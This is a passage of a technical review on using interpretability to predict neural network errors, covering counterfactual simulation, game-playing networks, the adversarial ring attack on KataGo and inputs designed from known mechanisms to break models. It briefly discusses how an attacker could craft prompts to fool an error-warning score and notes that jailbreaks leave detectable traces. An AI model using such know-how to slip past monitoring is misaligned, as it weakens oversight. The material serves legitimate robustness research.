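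Causal evidence from ordinary inputs would not have solved this problem, given the correlation of 0.24. So whether the evidence is correlational or causal matters less here than whether it extends to the inputs of interest. An indicator that only correlates with the rule can be good enough for choosing among networks from the same population, if someone has tested a sample of them on new inputs, but it is a poor basis for changing a network. Removing the sign-matching heads to get rid of the nesting rule would have strengthened the rule, and training a network to have more of these heads could produce the heads without the rule.

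### From many small networks to one large model

The correlation between hierarchical heads and nesting appears only across a population of networks. Li and colleagues could estimate it because they had trained 270 networks, each with at most about 150,000 parameters, and run all of them on the new strings. The developer of a large language model usually has one model, or a few that differ in many ways at once, and training hundreds of copies would be far too expensive.

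Even with a population of models, researchers also need to test some of them. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, score an image classifier by how similar its circuit for a class stays across picture styles, minus how similar its circuits for different classes are. Across 48 classifiers, the ranking by this score correlated at 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on an unfamiliar style. The score helps someone choose among the 48, but a single classifier's score means little until someone has compared it with the scores and accuracies of others. The method's theory assumes that better classifiers score higher, which Banerjee and colleagues checked by experiment but did not prove in general.

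Developers could instead find a sign in small networks and apply it to a large one, as Chou and colleagues did, but the results give some reason for caution. On the two larger vision transformers in their comparison, the markers gave the right choice in only 5 of 18 cases. The hierarchical heads also became less reliable when the networks came from an unfamiliar combination of settings, a much smaller change than going from a bracket network to a commercial language model.

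Researchers also have to know what to look for. Li and colleagues built a task with two known rules and searched for attention patterns that should accompany one of them. They discovered the first-symbol heuristic from the networks' answers to the new strings rather than from their attention patterns. A large model may have dozens of candidate rules for a task, most of which nobody has written down, and it may spread the work over many heads with several functions each. Current tools have not yet overcome these difficulties. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents that could also use tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

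Researchers can collect as many answers as they want from a single large model. They can then treat those answers as the population to study and look for signs inside the model that distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

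## Predicting which single answers will be wrong

Huang and colleagues wanted to predict which of a model's answers would be wrong after they changed the prompt, for example by switching the currency in a question about prices. They assumed that a model gets ordinary prompts right because it computes certain intermediate quantities, so if it fails to compute them on an unfamiliar prompt, its answer is probably wrong.

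### Transplanting a value into prompts with known answers

One task is to name the indirect object of a sentence. The model reads "Then, Anna and Paul were working at the school. Paul decided to give a book to" and should continue with "Anna", the name that appears only once. Earlier research suggested that models first work out whether the answer is the first or the second name, then copy the name in that position.

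Counterfactual simulation tests whether the model has computed the position:

1. Collect ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Use distributed alignment search on pairs of these prompts to find the directions in the residual stream that carry the position.
3. Run the model on a new prompt and copy its state along those directions into the model's runs on several of the collected prompts.
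4. Count how often the model then gives the answer that the rule predicts.

Suppose the new prompt is "Then, Maria and Tom were working at the shop. Maria decided to give a ring to", and the model answers "Tom". If it used the usual rule, its state should carry the value "second". Copying that value into the run on Anna and Paul should change the answer from "Anna" to "Paul". The score for the new prompt is

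score = transplants that produce the expected answer / all transplants

A score near 1 suggests that the model computed the position clearly. A mixture of answers suggests that "Tom" came from somewhere else and is more likely to be wrong. Using several receiving prompts reduces the influence of the names and places in any one of them.

The researcher can take the expected position from either the new prompt or the model's answer to it. Taking it from the prompt requires working out the right answer, so when nobody knows the right answer, the researcher can use only the model's answer.

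### Value probing and the competing methods

Counterfactual simulation is slow because every transplant needs another run of the model. Value probing avoids this. The researchers train a small classifier to distinguish "first" from "second", using only the directions that carry the position, and take its certainty as the score:

score = probability of the most likely value

The score is low when a state lies near the boundary between two values. Huang and colleagues suggest that it may also be low for states outside the region the values normally occupy, but a linear classifier doesn't guarantee this. Its confidence rises as a state moves away from the boundary, even far outside the normal range, just as a linear detector responds more strongly to an exaggerated cue.

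They compared these methods with two older ones. The first, confidence, is the average log-probability the model gave to either the first few tokens it wrote or only the tokens that state the answer. The second, a correctness probe, learns from examples of right and wrong answers to predict whether an answer is right. Researchers usually place the probe at a convenient position, such as the last token of the prompt, without checking that the model uses what the probe reads there. The new methods need no examples of wrong answers, which helps when errors are rare.

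A probe can read much more from a model than the model uses. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe read the right answer from the last layer in 73.9% of the trials where the model chose a wrong one, about 37 times the rate expected by chance.

### Five tasks and ten changes

Huang and colleagues mainly tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Besides naming the indirect object, the model had to judge whether a price fell between two limits, name the country a city is in, and answer multiple-choice questions. In the fifth task, the prompt told the model to pretend it knew nothing about Harry Potter and then asked which book a passage came from. An answer counted as correct if it did not reveal the book.

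They changed each task in two ways that lowered the model's accuracy without altering what the task required. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The measure was AUC-ROC, the same kind of ranking probability as in the bracket study. Here it is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75.

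On ordinary prompts, the correctness probe outperformed counterfactual simulation, scoring 0.955 to 0.907 on prices and 0.940 to 0.919 on the Harry Potter task. But the changes affected the probe much more.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence (best of four versions) | Probe at last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
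| Indirect object, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Countries, prompt in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Multiple choice, distracting option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and its advantage grew as the model got worse at the task. In one set of tests, the prompt gave two worked examples with cities from the same country. When that country was Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation both reached 0.93. When it was Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score reached only 0.74, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

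### How large is the gain?

Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods, which appears to mean percentage points of AUC-ROC. Counterfactual simulation averages 0.862 over the ten changes, compared with 0.723 for the best single earlier method, confidence in the first few tokens.

Someone who picked the best earlier method for each change would average about 0.80, which would cut the gain by more than half. But they would need to know in advance what the change will be and which method will suit it. Much of the benefit of counterfactual simulation is that it works reasonably well on all ten changes.

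The longer Harry Potter passages show how hard the choice would be. Confidence won there, by 0.931 to 0.860, but only when measured on the tokens that state the answer. That version scored 0.491 when the question was reworded, no better than guessing. Measuring confidence on the first few tokens worked slightly better on ordinary prompts, so a researcher choosing on that basis would have picked the version that scored 0.626 on the longer passages.

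The other exception was a multiple-choice test with "Alfa" and "Bravo" in place of A and B, where the correctness probe scored higher, 0.784 to 0.765. The known rule for multiple-choice questions covers how the model selects an option but not how it works out the answer to a question about law or algebra, so a model can select an option clearly and still be wrong.

### When the usual rule is a heuristic

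In all these tests, researchers checked a rule that was sound for its part of the task. Suppose instead that a network has learned to identify leap years by divisibility by 4, and that researchers collect correct answers from the years 1901 to 2099. Distributed alignment search would find the quantity "divisible by 4". The network would compute this quantity as clearly for 2100 as for 2096. Every transplant would produce "leap", so the wrong answer for 2100 would get a perfect score.

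Counterfactual simulation can detect when a model's usual mechanism has broken down, but not when that mechanism is a heuristic working normally outside its range. Huang and colleagues assume that a model which is consistently right must have a systematic solution. The divide-by-4 rule for leap years is always right from 1901 to 2099, so it would count as a systematic solution on those years.

Their changes were also mostly ones that happen by accident, such as typos, rewording and a switch of language. The closest to an attack was the distracting option in the multiple-choice task, which read "The correct answer is A". A real attacker who knows how the score works could look for prompts that produce a clear but wrong internal value. *At the Edge of Understanding* found that both typos and jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training, leave a trace in features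 extracted by sparse autoencoders, so a warning sign for accidents may also work for some attacks. But the single-step attacks that Gorton and Lewis studied left almost no such trace, even though they were not designed to avoid detection.

### A retest on computer code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, November 2026) tests both methods on a much less well understood task. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each program was correct. The researchers ran the programs to find out which verdicts were right. Averaged over working and faulty programs, the models' accuracy was between 57% and 74%.

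Nobody knows in detail how these models judge code. The researchers assumed only that each model has an internal verdict that determines whether it answers "Yes" or "No", and searched for six directions that carry it. They trained each predictor on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on new problems in the other two.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
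|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Correctness probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

On Qwen3-Coder, the new methods lost much less accuracy than the correctness probe when the language changed. Value probing beat the best older method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.04, a small but statistically significant lead. On gpt-oss, neither new method was significantly better than the older ones.

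Changing the type of problem hurt the predictors more. When Campos and colleagues trained them on programming-competition problems and tested them on practical tasks, all three trained methods scored between 0.45 and 0.49 on Qwen3-Coder, which is worse than guessing, while plain confidence scored 0.55.

Value probing generally did worse than counterfactual simulation in the original study, but on Qwen3-Coder it did equally well and needed no extra runs of the model. Value probes on six random directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61 in new languages, so the choice of directions mattered.

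The success rate of swaps was a poor guide to which directions would help predict errors. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the internal verdict changed the model's answer as intended more than 90% of the time, but a value probe there scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in new languages. Huang and colleagues had found that directions with more successful swaps usually predicted errors better, but that this relationship disappeared as the success rate approached 100%. They suggested that a model may compute some quantities easily whether or not its final answer is right.

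Campos and colleagues also found that the predictors mostly detected which problems were difficult. When the comparison was limited to verdicts on different programs for the same problem, every trained method scored about 0.62 on Qwen3-Coder in new languages. In a related test, the researchers predicted whether the programs themselves were correct. A probe applied to Qwen3-Coder's state before it had written any code scored 0.891 in the training language, compared with 0.886 for one applied after it had processed the finished program. Such a probe could warn a developer to test every solution to a problem, but it would do little to help choose among them.

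### Finding errors without a known rule

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for signs of error without first proposing a rule. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems in written steps. They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP while using only a few features at a time. For each step, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others. They trained a classifier to distinguish right steps from wrong ones by properties of the graph, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.

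On arithmetic, the classifier reached an AUC-ROC of 0.925, compared with 0.765 for the best competing method. On mathematical word problems, the figures were 0.702 and 0.626. The patterns that indicated an error differed greatly between kinds of problem, so applying the method to a new kind would probably require labelled errors from problems of that kind. Zhao and colleagues also think the method takes too much computation for routine checking.

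In their results on true-or-false logic, only 0.2% of the steps were wrong. With the threshold set to catch 95% of those errors, the classifier also flagged 79% of the right steps. In 10,000 steps, a developer would have to check about 7,900 flags to find 19 errors. AUC-ROC does not show how many of the flags are false alarms, because it does not depend on how common errors are. The same problem would affect counterfactual simulation on the longer Harry Potter passages, where 96% of the model's answers were right before the researchers balanced the test set.

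### From a warning to a search

All these methods score an input that someone already has. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) distinguishes predicting a property of the current run, such as whether its answer is right, from predicting what the model will do in future runs, for example after someone edits the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues found that their tools for reading a model's internal activity did not help agents predict the effects of such edits. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal connection between them.

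A developer could use a warning score to search for failures by generating many prompts and studying those with the lowest scores. This might reveal that a model has trouble with a particular currency or language before users encounter it. But the search can find a failure only if the prompt is in the pool and the failure lowers its score. For the leap-year network, a pool that stopped at 2099 would miss the failure at 2100, and adding 2100 would not help because its score would look normal.

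## Game-playing networks: look-ahead or pattern matching

Board games have exact rules, so a general procedure for playing them can work out where each possible move leads and compare the results. A heuristic uses only the current position, for instance by favouring any knight move that attacks two pieces at once. Nobody can search chess or Go to the end, so in practice the general procedure looks only a limited number of moves ahead. A network that picks a strong move in one pass could be using either method, or both.

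### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess engine that, in normal play, uses a neural network to guide a search through future positions. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network alone still reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It handles each of the 64 squares as a language model handles a token, so researchers can examine its state square by square.

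The researchers used chess puzzles with a single winning line. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should already represent the rook's move when it chooses the knight's. To exclude puzzles that simple patterns can solve, the researchers kept only the 22,500 or so that the network solved and a smaller, weaker version did not.

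For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weak one. They then did interchange interventions, running the strong network on the original board and replacing its internal state at one square at a time with the state from the altered board. In layer 10 of 15, replacing the state at the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares that were neither the altered square nor the landing square of either move, even the most influential lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

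One attention head often carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's. Setting a single number in its attention pattern to zero lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 numbers in the pattern together had much less effect. A probe also predicted the second move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

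This is strong evidence that the network uses future moves in hard positions that it solves. It doesn't show how the network finds those moves, or how often it looks ahead in ordinary games. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, and signs that the network considers alternative lines. But the mechanism varied with the type of position, and the attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered much more when the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved than in other puzzles. The reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues kept, up from 47% before filtering. Their averages therefore mostly describe one kind of tactic, and the network may have several specialised forms of look-ahead instead of one general search.

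### Finding the right move and not playing it

A network can also look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) checked which move the same chess network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. In these puzzles, the network showed much the same signs of look-ahead as in the puzzles it solved, though they were somewhat weaker.

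In 87.3% of these puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its later layers increasingly favoured safe play over attack, as measured by standard chess concepts such as king safety. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's state to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

That figure does not prove that caution had overridden a finished calculation. Most of the answers are sacrifices, so almost any push towards risk should help. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. The late layers that favour caution also improve the network's play overall, since reading the move one layer early lowers its tournament rating from 2268 to 1670.

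The result still helps predict failures. Someone who knew only about the look-ahead mechanism would expect the network to solve these puzzles. Knowing that late layers favour safety, they could identify winning sacrifices as a likely weakness. Training would probably have corrected the mistakes if such positions had come up, because when Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces the network's training targets, it devoted an average of 93.1% of its effort to the winning move.

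### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes on a small walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have trained networks to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without giving them a model of how the game works.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict the direction in which the network would next push a box off each square. Drawn as arrows on the grid, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving.

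To test whether the network follows these plans, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route, then edited the network's state to erase its plan for the short route and start one for the long route. When they edited the last layer, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With edits of similar size in random directions, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

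Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the method from the weights of a similar network. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means "push the box right from here", and others do the same for the other directions. The network builds a plan in these steps:

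1. It marks possible first pushes next to the boxes and possible last pushes next to the targets.
2. Its weights copy each mark to the next square along, so that chains grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet.
3. Walls produce negative numbers, which travel back along a chain and erase a dead end.
4. Where two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

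Clearing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for clearing the other 37 channels.

This comes close to a textbook search, but nothing in the method measures a route's length. The network normally takes the shorter route only because a shorter chain joins up first. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore predicted that it would take a longer route if that route had a head start. They built a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and edited the network's starting state so that each route lacked only two squares. The network chose the longer route. When the long route lacked three squares and the short one lacked two, it chose the short one. The prediction held, though only in a single level and with an artificial starting state.

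The mechanism also explains a more natural failure. The network trained on 10 × 10 grids, and earlier work had found that it could not solve a certain zigzag level on grids larger than 15 × 15. Taufeeque and colleagues saw that the marks fade as a chain grows. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each square passes on 80% of the signal. Then 11% is left after 10 squares and 1% after 20. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves 44% after 20 squares. In the real network, multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 solved the zigzag on grids of up to 25 × 25. Larger factors could leave the network stuck on a wrong route, as we would expect if bad plans no longer fade.

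Researchers knew about this failure before they could explain it. The explanation implies that the failure depends more on the distance a plan must cover than on the size of the grid. Taufeeque and colleagues still could not explain why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan.

### Othello and the laws of motion

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, then flips the trapped discs. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer network that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being shown the board. Probes can still recover the board layout from its internal state. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) did the same with seven language models and recovered the layout with up to 99% accuracy.

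A network could represent the board accurately without having a compact method for updating it. The July 2024 forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, by jylin04, found that OthelloGPT computes the board state using many independent rules, each covering a small area. The post presents as a best guess that the network uses only these rules, though the evidence could not rule out a single compact algorithm alongside them. A follow-up, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, describes rules that fire when a certain number of one player's discs lie in a given direction before one of the other player's discs.

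A set of rules like this can cover every case. Othello has only 960 ways to trap a line, counting every square where a player can place a disc, every direction and every possible number of trapped discs. A network with a correct rule for each would recognise every capture, like the 400-row table for leap years. Storing the rules separately might not even be wasteful, since a comment on the post points out that reusing one rule all over the board would not obviously take such a network fewer resources than storing a copy for each place. A list of the missing or wrong rules would help to predict errors, but we can't get that list just from knowing that the network is a "bag of heuristics".

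*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) tested for underlying laws in another way, by giving a trained model a small amount of data on a new task and examining how it extrapolated. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics from planetary orbits, for example, should readily learn to predict the forces on the planets, but the orbit model did not extrapolate as Newton's laws would require. The Othello models tended to extrapolate according to which moves were legal next rather than the full board. Two different boards can allow the same moves, so a model with this tendency may treat them alike.

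This is compatible with the probes' 99% accuracy, since a model may hold information that it makes little use of when learning something new. But the test involves further training, which changes the model, so poor extrapolation might reflect how the model learns from a few examples, even if the law is somewhere in its weights.

### The ring that beats Go programs

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a network with a search program, so it looks ahead. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) showed that KataGo still has a serious weakness.

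An attacker learned to beat the Go program KataGo by playing against fixed copies of it, starting with early versions and moving on to stronger ones with more search. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but could not see its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker itself loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

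KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. This stopped the original attacker but not retrained ones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and one they had trained through nine rounds of attack and defence.

| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
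|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any defence | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before any defence | original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | a new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, more such training | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
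| After nine rounds of attack and defence | last attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. More search helped, but did not remove the weakness. The search has to stop somewhere and use the network's estimate of who is ahead, so an error in that estimate can make a sound search return a wrong answer. KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings from the defences. The later attacks mostly varied the ring's size, its position or the stones inside it, which are differences people handle easily.

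### Could anyone have found it from the inside?

After developing the attack, Wang and colleagues looked inside KataGo. They compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, which completed or broke the ring but barely changed the real state of the game. KataGo often evaluated the two positions very differently. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels. But other differences between the versions with and without this training began around layer 21, so the channels may only reflect a mistake that arises earlier in the network.

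Wu proposed that the network may pass information about liberties from stone to stone, and that in a ring it may not detect when that information has come full circle. For example, if a ring of 12 stones has 4 liberties and each layer passes the running count one stone further, the count has gone round three times after 36 layers. The network then counts 12 liberties instead of 4 and greatly overestimates how safe the ring is.

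This remains a hypothesis, and one later result complicates it. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which mainly passes information between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, to play Go, and ring attacks beat it too. A transformer could still learn to pass liberties from stone to stone, but its design does not require it to. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself that share its blind spots. That would explain why training never corrected the mistake, but not how the network makes it. If an interchange intervention that copied the layer-26 channels from the broken ring into the complete one corrected KataGo's judgement, those channels would be part of the mechanism.

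To find the weakness before the attacker did, researchers would have had to work out how KataGo decides whether a group is safe, then which shapes would mislead that method. Taufeeque and colleagues did something similar for a Sokoban network, but it had only 96 channels, compared with about 10,000 in KataGo's. The suspicious channels in layer 26 also stood out only because Wang and colleagues had rings to compare. Rings are so rare in normal play that a survey of ordinary games would probably have missed those channels.

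Anyone who had thought of rings could have tested KataGo without looking inside the network, by changing one stone to break a ring and watching its estimate of who was winning. Internal analysis would have been useful earlier, for suggesting that rings might be a problem. If Wu is right, the clue would have been a count that travels along connected stones with nothing to mark where it started.

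## Using a known mechanism to design an input that breaks it

Researchers who know how a network does something can try to design an input that its mechanism should handle badly. Language models learn to start a new line when the next word won't fit, because much of their training text, such as old emails and source code, has lines of limited width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, then used that knowledge to make it fail.

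### How the model counts characters

Their main example is a passage with lines of at most 50 characters. The last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters including the space, so the model should break the line first. A shorter word such as "tin" would fit. The rule is roughly

start a new line if line width − characters so far < length of the next word, counting the space before it

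None of these quantities appears in the text, and tokens don't come with their lengths attached. The model estimates them in four steps:

1. To count the characters so far, attention heads in the first two layers look back to the last line break. Together they multiply the number of tokens since the break by about 4, the average length of a token, and correct for unusually long or short ones.
2. To measure the line width, a partly different set of heads looks from each line break back to the previous one and counts the characters between them.
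3. Boundary heads compare the two counts. Each attends to the last line break when the current count is slightly below the width, and different heads respond at different distances from the edge.
4. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the word the model is about to write.

Gurnee and colleagues tested part of this account by changing the model's state along six directions in the residual stream, replacing its values for the current count with its average values for other counts. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

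### From code listings to an illusion

To look for a weakness, the researchers checked what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended to the string "@@" instead. This string appears in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file and where it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the line break.

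Treating "@@" as a starting point is a heuristic that suits git diffs, and ordinary prose containing "@@" is a separating input. The researchers inserted the string into the aluminum passage without changing line lengths. The insertion made the heads attend to "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and it disrupted the model's prediction of a new line.

The simple rule does not obviously predict this. If the heads measured an earlier line from "@@", the line would seem shorter than it is, which should make the model break sooner. But the boundary heads respond when the count is just below the width, so with a count of 42 and an apparent width of 20, say, they might give no signal. Alternatively, the divided attention may have made the model's estimate of the width less precise. Reading that estimate after the insertion would help decide between these explanations.

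A second experiment gives clearer evidence of the direction of the error. The researchers asked the model directly which of two texts was shorter, and "@@" distorted its answer whichever option came first. But when the text after "@@" was longer than the alternative, the model chose the alternative as shorter. We would expect both results if the model measured length from "@@" onwards.

### Testing 180 other strings

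Any stray characters might disturb a model, so Gurnee and colleagues also inserted 180 two-character strings at the same two positions. In the original passage, the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. Most of the strings changed this probability moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely continuation. Strings of two identical characters were not clearly more disruptive than the rest. The researchers list seven strings that disrupted the prediction substantially, including "@@", ">>", "}}" and "||". Most of the seven seem to come from code.

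A string picked at random from the 180 would have had about a 4% chance of being one of those seven, so "@@" probably didn't succeed by luck. The strings that disrupted the counting heads' attention most also tended to change the probability most. This correlation supports the explanation, but it comes from one passage, and a string that affects the model in some other way might disrupt the heads' attention too. A stronger test would leave "@@" in the text and force the heads back to their original attention pattern. If the probability then returned to about 0.79, that would show that the disrupted attention had caused the change.

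### Looking for the same mechanism in open models

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026), from the technology company T-Tech, tested whether open models also count characters. Sinii and Balagansky wrapped 1,000 documents into lines of up to 150 characters, measured how often each model correctly predicted a line break, and trained probes to read the character count at each layer. In the table, a probe score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

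| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Layer where the probe did best | Best probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 6 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 3 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 6 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 |

The largest GPT-2 model did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, which Sinii and Balagansky attribute mainly to differences in training data. Probes recovered the count about equally well from both Pythia models, but the larger model predicted line breaks much more accurately, so having the count is not enough. The smaller Pythia model may be worse at estimating the width, predicting the next word or combining the two.

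The results differ from Anthropic's in where and how the models store the count. In Claude, a probe scored 0.985 after layer 1, while probe scores didn't peak in the first two layers of any open model. Three directions captured most of the variation in most open models, compared with six in Claude. Some of these differences could come from the test setup, since Sinii and Balagansky used one line width and Gurnee and colleagues used widths from 15 to 150.

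Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar geometry in other tasks, using two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. The models represented table columns roughly along a single line and indentation levels in two or three dimensions, but the sizes of numbers showed no clear order. Qwen's attention heads rearranged the indentation levels much more strongly than Gemma's did, although probes could read the levels about equally well in both. Bracket depth also seemed to lie along one line, but this is weak evidence of a count, because in the example they plot, depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 stood apart.

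These studies suggest that many models track position, but neither tested the heads that "@@" disrupts or inserted "@@" into wrapped prose. The same string may not work on Gemma or Qwen, because their heads may use other cues to find the start of a line.

### Image patches and misleading words

Researchers had used a network's internals to design inputs that break it before. In 2019 Shan Carter and colleagues published *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, which maps the patterns that an image classifier detects and the labels each pattern supports. When they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", they noticed a round, shiny, metallic pattern that supported "scuba diver" but supported "steam locomotive" most strongly. The network was apparently using its train detector to recognise air tanks. They predicted that pasting a train into a picture of a snorkeller would change the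 label to "scuba diver". They also predicted that adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale would change the label to "great white shark", because one detector responded both to a baseball's red stitching and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth.

They tested sample patches on 1,000 images from each original class. The patches produced the intended label about two times in five, or about half the time when the researchers chose the best corner and size. A patch of noodles, meant to turn a frying pan into a wok, was less effective in the example they show. The researchers afterwards attributed this to noodles only slightly favouring "wok" over "frying pan" on the map.

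Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched automatically for a logical description of each neuron in an image classifier. One neuron, described as "water or river, but not blue", supported the label "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture blue, the label changed to "grotto", both in that classifier and in several others. Another neuron supported "clean room" but also responded to igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor made the original classifier label it "clean room", but did not have this effect across the other networks. This suggests that the blue water probably exploited a bias in the training images the networks shared, while the igloo probably exploited a quirk of the original classifier.

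They also tested a model that judges whether one sentence implies another. It had a neuron that treated "nobody" in the second sentence as a sign of contradiction. Given a first sentence about three women preparing a meal, the model labeled "The ladies are cooking" as implied but "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" as a contradiction. The first sentence doesn't settle whether anyone else was cooking, so the right answer was "neither".

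Mu and Andreas present individual examples but no overall success rate. Their image descriptions also cover only the strongest 0.5% of a neuron's activations, so a pasted object that activates a neuron moderately could have an effect the description does not predict. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) set out to address this limitation in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*.

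*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) examines CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. Some of CLIP's neurons respond both to a thing and to writing about it. One fires for piggy banks and for the string "$$$", which suggested that writing could override an object's appearance. Dollar signs made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank, and a paper label reading "iPod" made it classify an apple as an iPod. Handwritten labels often caused such mistakes too. Better-worded candidate descriptions later reduced these mistakes significantly, so the failure depended partly on which descriptions testers gave the model to choose from.

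### Repeating both names

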